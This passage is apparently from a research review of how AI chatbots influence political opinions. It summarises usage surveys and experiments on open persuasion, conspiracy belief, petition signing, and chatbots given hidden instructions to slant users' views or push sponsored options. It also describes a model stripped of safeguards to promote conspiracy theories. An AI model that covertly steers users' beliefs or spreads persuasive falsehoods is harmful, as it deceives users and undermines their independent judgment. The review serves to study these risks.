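or 23%. With 100 conversations each, it would be 40%.

About half of US adults use chatbots, so 23% of users is roughly 11% of adults. The true share would probably be lower, because the people most interested in politics would account for many of the 255 conversations. That is consistent with the 8% Pew found in October. The match is partly luck, since the figure of 50 conversations is a guess and Claude's users aren't typical, but it shows that the logs and the surveys can both be accurate.

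The same calculation limits how many people could have asked for a voting recommendation. If 0.01% of the 50,000 conversations included such a request, that would be five conversations, from at most five of the 1,000 users. Unless people have far more than 50 conversations each, the September logs make it unlikely that a large share of Claude's users were asking it whom to vote for.

Faulty memory and different ideas of what counts as politics may explain some of the remaining gap. A person who asked how tariffs would affect the price of a car may not remember it as a political question. Someone else may exaggerate how much research they did before voting. Researchers could test this by comparing people's survey answers with their chat histories. The Princeton team had access to 160 people's ChatGPT accounts, with their consent, but used them to send a fixed set of questions and record the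 replies.

### Who asks

In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. The figure was 21% among voters of colour and 12% among white voters. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* notes that younger voters and voters of colour have been among the most persuadable in recent elections, and argues that AI could decide close races.

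The poll also contains evidence against this. Only 9% of voters who were undecided about the congressional elections expected to ask a chatbot, compared with 15% of those backing Democrats and 17% of those backing Republicans. Undecided voters were less likely to use any of the sources in the poll, so their lower figure probably reflects a lack of interest in politics more than a dislike of chatbots. People who ask chatbots about politics may therefore be unusually engaged, and many of them have already chosen a side.

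Even a strong slant would then have a limited effect on the total vote. If 8% of voters ask a chatbot about the election, and its answers raise one candidate's support among them by 5 percentage points, that candidate gains 0.08 × 5, or 0.4 points overall. That could decide a very close race, but only if the answers push most of those voters in the same direction.

Smaller contests may be more vulnerable to slanted chatbot answers. Anthropic found that most people who asked about the midterms wanted information, but those asking about low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding. A committed Democrat who would never ask a chatbot about the Senate race may know nothing about the four people running for county judge. These races also get less news coverage that could contradict a slanted answer.

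### A voter who talked through his ballot

NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, then told it his political beliefs. He usually votes for Republicans, but not for those in Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and he leans left on immigration. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates using criteria he chose. Other voters told NPR that they used chatbots for races with little news coverage or to check viral claims.

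The story shows that some people rely on a chatbot for much more than a polling station's address. It also shows a weakness of the logs, because an evening like Johnson's could count as one conversation, the same as a one-line question about a deadline. It might not count as a request for a recommendation either, since he was comparing candidates against his own criteria.

NPR's report can't show how common such voters are, because NPR was looking for people who use chatbots this way. We also don't know how Johnson would have voted without ChatGPT. NPR wrongly says that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 42% of all adults do, or about 86% of users, and their searches could be about anything.

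Johnson called ChatGPT "kind of a people pleaser", and some evidence supports him. In the last days before the midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project put the same election questions to its 160 participants' ChatGPT accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models from different companies rated the slant of each answer without access to the memory setting. In the preliminary results, turning memory on moved answers towards the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small shift. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

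### AI answers that nobody asked for

Many people who never open a chatbot still read AI-written text, because search engines put AI summaries above their results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of US adults read these summaries, a larger share than use chatbots. Another 10% weren't sure whether they did.

More voters could easily encounter AI-written political information through Google's search summaries than through chatbots. In the Change Research poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Nobody outside Google seems to know how often a search about a candidate produces an AI summary. But if only a quarter of those voters saw one, they would make up 15.5% of all registered voters, slightly more than the share who planned to ask a chatbot.

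A summary probably affects each person less, because it is usually a short paragraph and most readers won't argue with it for hours, as they might with a chatbot. But people who distrust chatbots can choose not to use them, whereas a summary appears above the links they were looking for.

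## Experiments with one openly persuasive conversation

Arguing about politics with a chatbot often changes people's views. Researchers have tested this on well over 100,000 participants, mostly in survey experiments with the same simple design.

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group then talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. The control group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions, or has no conversation at all. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the first group averages 50 and the control group averages 41, the conversation had an effect of 9 points.

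The control group matters because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Someone who answered 90 on a whim will probably answer a bit lower next time. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted about pets, firefighters or the medical system.

An effect of 9 points is a change in the average rating, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Some researchers instead count the share of people who support a policy, but the two measures aren't directly comparable.

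### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest of these studies, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points towards its side, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points. Among people contacted again a month after talking to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

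Bigger models were slightly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, but not among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the 3.2 points that Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive, perhaps unintentionally, through post-training that users can't see.

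The researchers also trained for persuasion directly, using more than 56,000 conversations to build a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open models, this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. The smaller one, which can run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to the companies' own models. Still, a group with little money could use it to match a commercial chatbot from 2024 without having to get past the maker's safeguards.

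Personal information made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Some chatbots received the participant's opening view and reasons, and the researchers trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found, in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), that tailored messages weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are somewhat reassuring for people who worry about what chatbots remember, but a short questionnaire reveals much less about a person than months of private conversations.

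The evidence is more divided on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message does. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction. In the conspiracy research, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue (plausible range 58% to 101%). Most of the effect probably comes from the argument, and the back-and-forth adds a smaller amount.

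Instructions to the chatbot made a larger difference than personal information. Hackenburg and colleagues compared a bare request to be persuasive with several general styles of argument. Telling the chatbot to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values made it less persuasive than the bare request. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions tested.

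### More claims, more errors

The chatbots' facts were often wrong, and the most persuasive versions tended to be the least accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims were more accurate than not. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. This version was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version of GPT-4o, which was less persuasive.

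The researchers then estimated what would happen if somebody combined the most effective model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average version. That works out at

22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 6.8 inaccurate claims, against 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.9

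so a person would hear more than seven times as many false statements while becoming more convinced.

The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies aren't more compelling than truth. A model that has to keep making claims probably runs out of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods persuade by telling one model to make things up, which didn't make it more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

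Greater persuasiveness doesn't always mean lower accuracy. When the researchers trained open models to imitate successful earlier conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. Other things being equal, larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. The main danger is that someone who trains a model only for persuasion has no reason to notice its errors.

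### Voters in the US, Canada and Poland

Opinions about candidates in a national election are harder to change than opinions about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots in three countries campaign for one of the two main candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 presidential election. They said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and were then randomly paired with a chatbot that supported one or the other. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

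*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that three rounds of messages raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Support barely changed among people who already backed that candidate. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports a shift of almost 4 points among Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot, and more than 2 among Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

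The effects were much larger elsewhere. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people respectively, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Chatbots there moved opponents by about 10 points. In an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts, they moved views on legalising psychedelic drugs by roughly 10 to 14 points. One likely reason for the larger effects is that by late 2024 most Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. If that explains the difference, it is another reason to expect chatbots to have more influence in obscure contests.

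Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about personality, and giving facts was among the strongest predictors of success. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models have more or better information about one side. The fact-checking could also have been biased toward one side, or the right-wing candidates' campaigns could have given the models less accurate material to repeat.

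Rand, who also worked on this study, told The Star's *Studies* (2025) that such effects are enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions. Vargiu and Nai compare them with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose because a 3-point rise in someone's rating of a candidate may not change their vote, and most advertising figures come from different people in different settings.

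### Chatbots against a campaign video

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both kinds of persuasion in one experiment. In August 2025 they again used the question about college fees for undocumented immigrants. Some participants talked to a chatbot, some watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate making the case, and the control group watched a video about something else. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported lower fees by 20.3 percentage points, and the advocate's video raised it by 13.5.

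On a second issue, a $15 minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advocate's video with a blank page. The researchers instead used the effect of a similar video from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two studies' participants. They estimated the video's effect at 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier study had used an older model and found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

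This doesn't show that chatbots argue better than people. The chatbots wrote a median of 614 words, which would take about four minutes to read aloud, and could reply to objections. A human advocate with the same time and chance to reply might do as well. The video is still a sensible comparison for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, if the campaign can get voters to talk to a chatbot.

In November 2025, Chen and colleagues compared newer models in an experiment with another 6,157 participants. This time, every chatbot argued against the participant's view. Half the chatbots had only a plain instruction to persuade, and the other half also had the instruction about facts and evidence from Hackenburg's study. The table shows the effect in percentage points.

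| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Claude ranks first and Grok last, as they did in August. These estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 2 to 5 points, but on the minimum wage alone the gap between Claude (16.7) and Grok (10.7) is too large to attribute to chance. The ranking also depends on the instruction. GPT-5 had the highest estimate of all with the plain instruction, and it fell behind only because the instruction about facts nearly halved its effect. That instruction had made older GPT models more persuasive in Hackenburg's experiments, so a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next.

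Chen and colleagues tried to work out why by having another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten kinds of argument. Urging the participant to do something, such as contacting a representative, had the strongest association with attitude change, while naming sources and numbers had essentially none. GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the plain instruction. But a chatbot may be more likely to urge action after the person has changed their mind, in which case the urging would be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

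On both issues, the chatbots were also more successful at moving people towards the Democratic position than the Republican one. The researchers couldn't randomise which side participants started on, so this may not be due to the left-leaning slant that other researchers have found. Conservatives who do paid online studies may just be easier to persuade.

### From opinions to actions

People who change their answers on a questionnaire may not act any differently. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition, child poverty and electoral reform. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The two studies included 14,779 UK adults,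 and the control groups had conversations about neutral topics such as recycling.

In the first study, in September 2025, a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, with newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first study also gave the organisation about 8 pence more out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money for it, but that effect disappeared without the child poverty petition.

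Versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes more did not reliably gather more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. These correlations compare chatbots rather than people, so a person's opinion may still affect whether they sign. The researchers could also easily have missed a moderate correlation in the second study, because they tested only eight strategies, all of which raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

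The studies provide better evidence that attitudes and actions change for different reasons. In the first study, chatbot versions that participants said taught them more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but didn't produce more signatures (−0.15). In the second, focusing on facts about the issue was among the best of the eight approaches at changing attitudes and the worst at getting signatures. A mixture of approaches worked best. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did.

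A campaign could therefore get thousands of signatures from sympathisers without changing anyone's mind, and an experiment that measured only opinions would miss this effect. But signing a petition takes only a minute, and these participants had just had seven minutes of encouragement to do it. The result may not carry over to harder actions, such as going to a protest or voting for a different party.

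### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same design has produced some of the most hopeful results in this field. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published in Science in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A chatbot then answered those reasons with evidence. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another. Many psychologists had assumed that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and that evidence would therefore do little to change them.

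The 2026 follow-up, with 2,193 Americans, supports the original finding. In its second experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 out of 100 after a conversation. Among people who started above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

Only people who rated their theory at 50 or higher could take part, so their initial answers were bunched together, and a modest change looks large when measured in standard deviations. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points, which is 0.70 SD when divided by the spread of answers before the conversation (15.6) but 0.44 SD when divided by the spread afterwards (24.6). Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which the average reduction was 0.45 SD, well below the two original figures.

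Costello and colleagues also removed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. Belief still fell by 9 to 14 points when the chatbot was told only to inform, when it wrote half as much, when the exchange was presented as a debate, or when people were told beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. When the chatbot had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The study was too small to detect differences of less than about 6 points, so some of the other features may matter a little. But most of the effect seems to come from the evidence, and a person with the right facts to hand might be as persuasive.

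### And into them

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for or against it. In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o that they had stripped of its safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had almost the same effects (11.9 and 12.9 points), and it attempted to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

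Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In another test, hearing the case against a theory clearly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while hearing the case for it had little effect on the posts.

A simple instruction also worked as a safeguard. When the researchers told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, false statements fell from 23% of its claims to 6% when it was promoting a theory, and the rise in belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its ability to argue against theories hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg's finding that invented facts add no persuasive power, but most political questions have true and relevant arguments on both sides, whereas a chatbot claiming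 that aircraft trails are a government plot has few true arguments to use. Belief still rose by 4.6 points, which suggests that the chatbot can mislead people by carefully selecting true statements.

Afterwards, a chatbot told participants that they had heard false claims and corrected each one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The correction came within minutes, though, and dealt with exactly the claims each person had just heard. People misled by a chatbot at home wouldn't normally get such a correction.

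GPT-5.2, a later model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Developers can evidently build in that refusal, so how well a chatbot spreads falsehoods depends partly on what its owner wants. A government or company that controls a model could omit this safeguard or remove it, as the researchers did with GPT-4o.

### Learning facts from a chatbot

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics want information rather than an argument. In a trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 UK residents research two of four subjects (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Participants rated true and false statements about all four subjects on a seven-point scale before and after their research, so the two subjects they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

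Researching with either chatbots or search made people better at telling true statements from false ones. The gap between their ratings of true and false statements grew by about 0.26 points more on the subjects they had researched than on the others. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 points. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

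"As effective as search" fairly summarizes the best estimate, but the trial doesn't prove that the two are equal. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and the researchers had decided in advance to treat only differences within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The real difference could therefore be up to half the size of the whole benefit. The trial shows that people can learn about four well-documented subjects from chatbots meant to help them, which is different from using a chatbot whose owner wants to mislead them.

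In a further study with 1,711 participants, the researchers told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen view or to agree with whatever the user already believed. Neither version affected people's knowledge or opinions differently from ordinary GPT-4o. This is surprising given Hackenburg's results. The most likely explanation is that these participants had set out to research a subject and could steer the conversation with their own questions. An instruction to persuade may have much less effect on someone who is looking something up.

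Looking up information also moved people slightly towards progressive positions, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. If researchers had tested only chatbots, they might have blamed the shift on political bias in the models.

### Paid attention, an assigned topic and a single sitting

Nearly everyone in these experiments was paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants kept talking for longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But these people had already chosen to spend their time on a study, without everyday distractions such as television or messages from friends. The researchers reweighted their sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education and got almost the same results, though reweighting can't correct for differences between people who sign up for studies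 and people who never would.

The researchers also chose the topic. Outside a study, a person who dislikes talking about immigration can avoid mentioning it. Participants heard only one side. During a real campaign, a voter who has just talked to a pro-Harris chatbot may then watch a Trump advertisement or argue with a relative who supports Trump, and the two influences could partly cancel out.

Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and adjusted their second answer to be polite. Politeness can't explain all the results, since part of the effect remained a month later and thousands of people signed a petition with their real names. But it could inflate ratings that people give seconds after a conversation ends.

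Experiments with a single conversation could understate or overstate how persuasive chatbots are. More than half of the effect on political views typically fades within a month, but someone who talks to the same chatbot every day might hear the argument again before then. They might also trust a familiar assistant more than one they use only for a survey. But a chatbot that argued this openly every day would soon become tiresome, and the passing mentions that Velez and colleagues tested had much less effect than one open conversation.

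## Experiments with hidden persuasion

A company that wanted to change its users' politics would probably not tell them. Researchers have imitated this by giving people a chatbot or writing tool with an undisclosed slant. The slant usually changed people's views or choices when the study set the topic, but it changed their views very little when they used a chatbot for whatever they liked over eight weeks.

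### Slanted help with an assigned task

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, based on the early OpenAI model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for half of these people and criticise it for the other half. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it took as people who wrote unaided.

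In a questionnaire afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Being in a hurry might lead people to accept suggestions they disagree with, but it wouldn't explain these differences. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with it, and 30% of those who disagreed, found the suggestions unbalanced.

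*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments, with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes also moved towards the assistant's side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, so the effect extends to subjects that many people feel strongly about.

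*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots that gave political advice. The 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each used a version of GPT-3.5 that was secretly liberal, secretly conservative or neutral. In one task, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They drew up a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those made by participants with the neutral chatbot.

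The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative chatbot talked more about security, for example.

In the other task, people learned about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of their opening questions just asked what the subject was. The slant still affected their opinions, whereas Luettgau and colleagues found that an instruction to persuade made no difference to people researching a subject. The most likely explanation is that Luettgau's participants already knew something about immigration and climate change, while few people have a view on covenant marriage.

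Fisher and colleagues also found that 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and that those who did were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Neither result is very firm, because half the participants could have answered the yes-or-no question correctly by guessing, and the sample was too small to rule out that noticing the slant modestly reduced its influence.

Hiding the intent to persuade seems to make persuasion weaker. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. The share rose to 61.2% when the chatbot had instructions to push those books, but was 40.7% when it also had instructions to hide what it was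 doing, so concealment removed about 60% of the effect of pushing. Concealment also made the slant harder to spot, with 14.6% of people reporting any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot pushed without hiding it. Most people care less about which novel they choose than about their political opinions, so the exact figures may not carry over to political persuasion.

People may also be satisfied with bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which most participants called their chatbot helpful even though it had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option.

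In all of these studies, the task itself raised the subject on which the chatbot was biased. In everyday use, a chatbot with a hidden agenda has to wait for the user to mention something relevant, or it may look as odd as Grok did when it brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot platform to study hidden persuasion. In the summer of 2026 they emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The platform had web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked people who already used another chatbot to bring a summary of their preferences from it. For four weeks, participants used the platform for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, to become familiar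 with it before any persuasion about the main topic began. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active participants to three groups.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden persuasion | 1,422 | Secretly argued about basic income | About autumn |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Openly argued about basic income |
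| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | About autumn |

The chatbot argued against each participant's existing view on universal basic income. If a participant had no view, the researchers picked a side at random. In a hidden instruction, they told the chatbot to add one or two sentences making its case when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do this only once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Someone who asked for help with a budget after losing a job might get a sensible plan, followed by a remark that a basic income would cost too much.

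The researchers chose basic income to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, and everyday questions about work and money offer many ways to bring it up. They also tested the instruction beforehand on the opening messages of participants' real conversations, and picked a wording that often raised the topic without seeming forced.

At the end, participants rated three statements about basic income. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion had moved the average rating by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, while one open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD. The hidden persuasion changed the share of people who would vote for a payment of $1,500 a month by only 1 percentage point. Participants also answered one of the questions in weekly surveys, which showed no sign of an effect building up over time.

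### Rare messages and weak ones

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of its conversations with the hidden-persuasion group. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points, and moved those people by an estimated 0.068 SD. If they had moved as much as people did after an open conversation, the average effect would have been

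0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

or about five times what the researchers found. So the weakness of the hidden messages reduced the effect more than their rarity did.

One reason is that the chatbot's mentions of basic income were short. When it brought up the subject, the sentences naming it had a median total of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard the chatbot argue its side at all heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, so many of them got fewer words on the subject in eight weeks than people in the open conversation got in one session. The mentions also came at the end of an answer about something else, such as a budget, so users had little reason to argue back.

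The models could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people before the launch, one open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people with more openings moved further. They ran participants' earlier conversations through the hidden instruction to predict how often each person would give the chatbot an opening. The third with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views moved no more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The hidden-persuasion group averaged about 1.2 such conversations for an effect of 0.034 SD. If every conversation added the same amount, the top third should have moved further than the bottom third by

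(1.87 − 0.78) × 0.034 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.03 SD

The experiment could barely detect an effect of that size in the whole sample, and had little chance of detecting it in a comparison that used only two thirds of the participants.

### The delay before the final survey

The comparison with the open conversation is also somewhat unfair. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, but someone in the hidden-persuasion group might have last heard about basic income in August. Views often drift back in that time. The effect was larger among people who had a recent conversation in which the chatbot could have raised the topic, as expected if hidden persuasion works but fades.

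| Last opening before the final survey | People | Effect on everyone assigned (SD) | Effect on those exposed (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 24 hours | 623 | 0.099 | 0.14 |
| Within 7 days | 1,834 | 0.059 | 0.087 |
| Any time or never | 2,566 | 0.034 | 0.068 |

Fading doesn't explain all of this, because people with a recent opening were also more likely to have heard the chatbot's argument at some point. About 70% of them had, compared with about half of everyone (the third column divided by the fourth). Some of it is probably chance. The overall average of 0.034 implies that the 732 people without an opening in the last week moved about 0.03 SD in the wrong direction, and there is no obvious reason why a few remarks would cause that. The researchers also did this analysis after the fact and didn't randomise who had a recent opening.

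We can make a rough allowance for fading by using Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that about 40% of the effect of an open conversation was left after a month. That would reduce 0.36 to about 0.14, and with the same exposure we would expect

0.51 × 0.14 ≈ 0.07

from hidden persuasion, still twice the measured effect. The allowance is generous, because nearly half of the people who encountered basic income first did so in the last three weeks. Fading could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

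Velez and colleagues had planned a second final survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. They cancelled it because the effect of the hidden persuasion was so small.

### What users noticed

Even these brief remarks slightly worsened people's impression of the platform. Compared with the control group, people in the hidden-instruction group were more likely to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD) and that it was biased (by 0.120 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (both by 0.113 SD). Each difference is a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation increased the sense of being persuaded far more, by 1.55 SD.

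Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost because users might leave, but their evidence is thin. The results only just passed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for asking several questions. Trust in the platform didn't fall, and people sent about as many messages as the control group, although they were paid to keep chatting. People's answers about a research platform they are about to stop using may not predict whether they would abandon a chatbot that holds years of their conversations.

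We also can't tell from the experiment how many people identified what the chatbot was pushing. Asking people whether a chatbot seemed biased may remind them of a remark they had ignored at the time. On the other hand, the participants' impressions were private, while real users could discuss theirs with each other. If a chatbot with millions of users kept mentioning basic income, somebody would probably post about it.

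Users might like a chatbot's answers less if a company made it argue more forcefully. The researchers took 437 opening messages from the hidden-persuasion group and generated new replies using the instruction for open persuasion. A model trained to predict which answers people prefer rated the original replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the new ones. The model only approximates real users' preferences, but the result is consistent with users' dislike of the open conversation.

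### A hidden slant on social media

In the third week of the familiarisation period, Velez and colleagues ran a side experiment that deserves more attention than their conclusions give it. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, avoid mentioning any harms unprompted and steer web searches towards favourable studies. The other half received a balanced account.

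The slanted version moved views by 0.168 SD in favour of social media. Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed the instruction, the effect was 0.101 SD. It then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several weeks, and after about nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03 SD, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who had used the slanted version were also less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, and this difference was still visible eight weeks later.

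This persuasion was also hidden, yet its immediate effect was about five times that of the hidden instruction about basic income. The main difference is that everyone had a reason to discuss the subject, so the chatbot could give a full answer instead of adding a remark. Concealment alone therefore doesn't explain why the main experiment found so little effect. The comparison is loose because the topics and questions differed and the researchers measured the social media effect much sooner. They also hadn't preregistered this test by publishing a plan for it in advance.

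### How far the main result reaches

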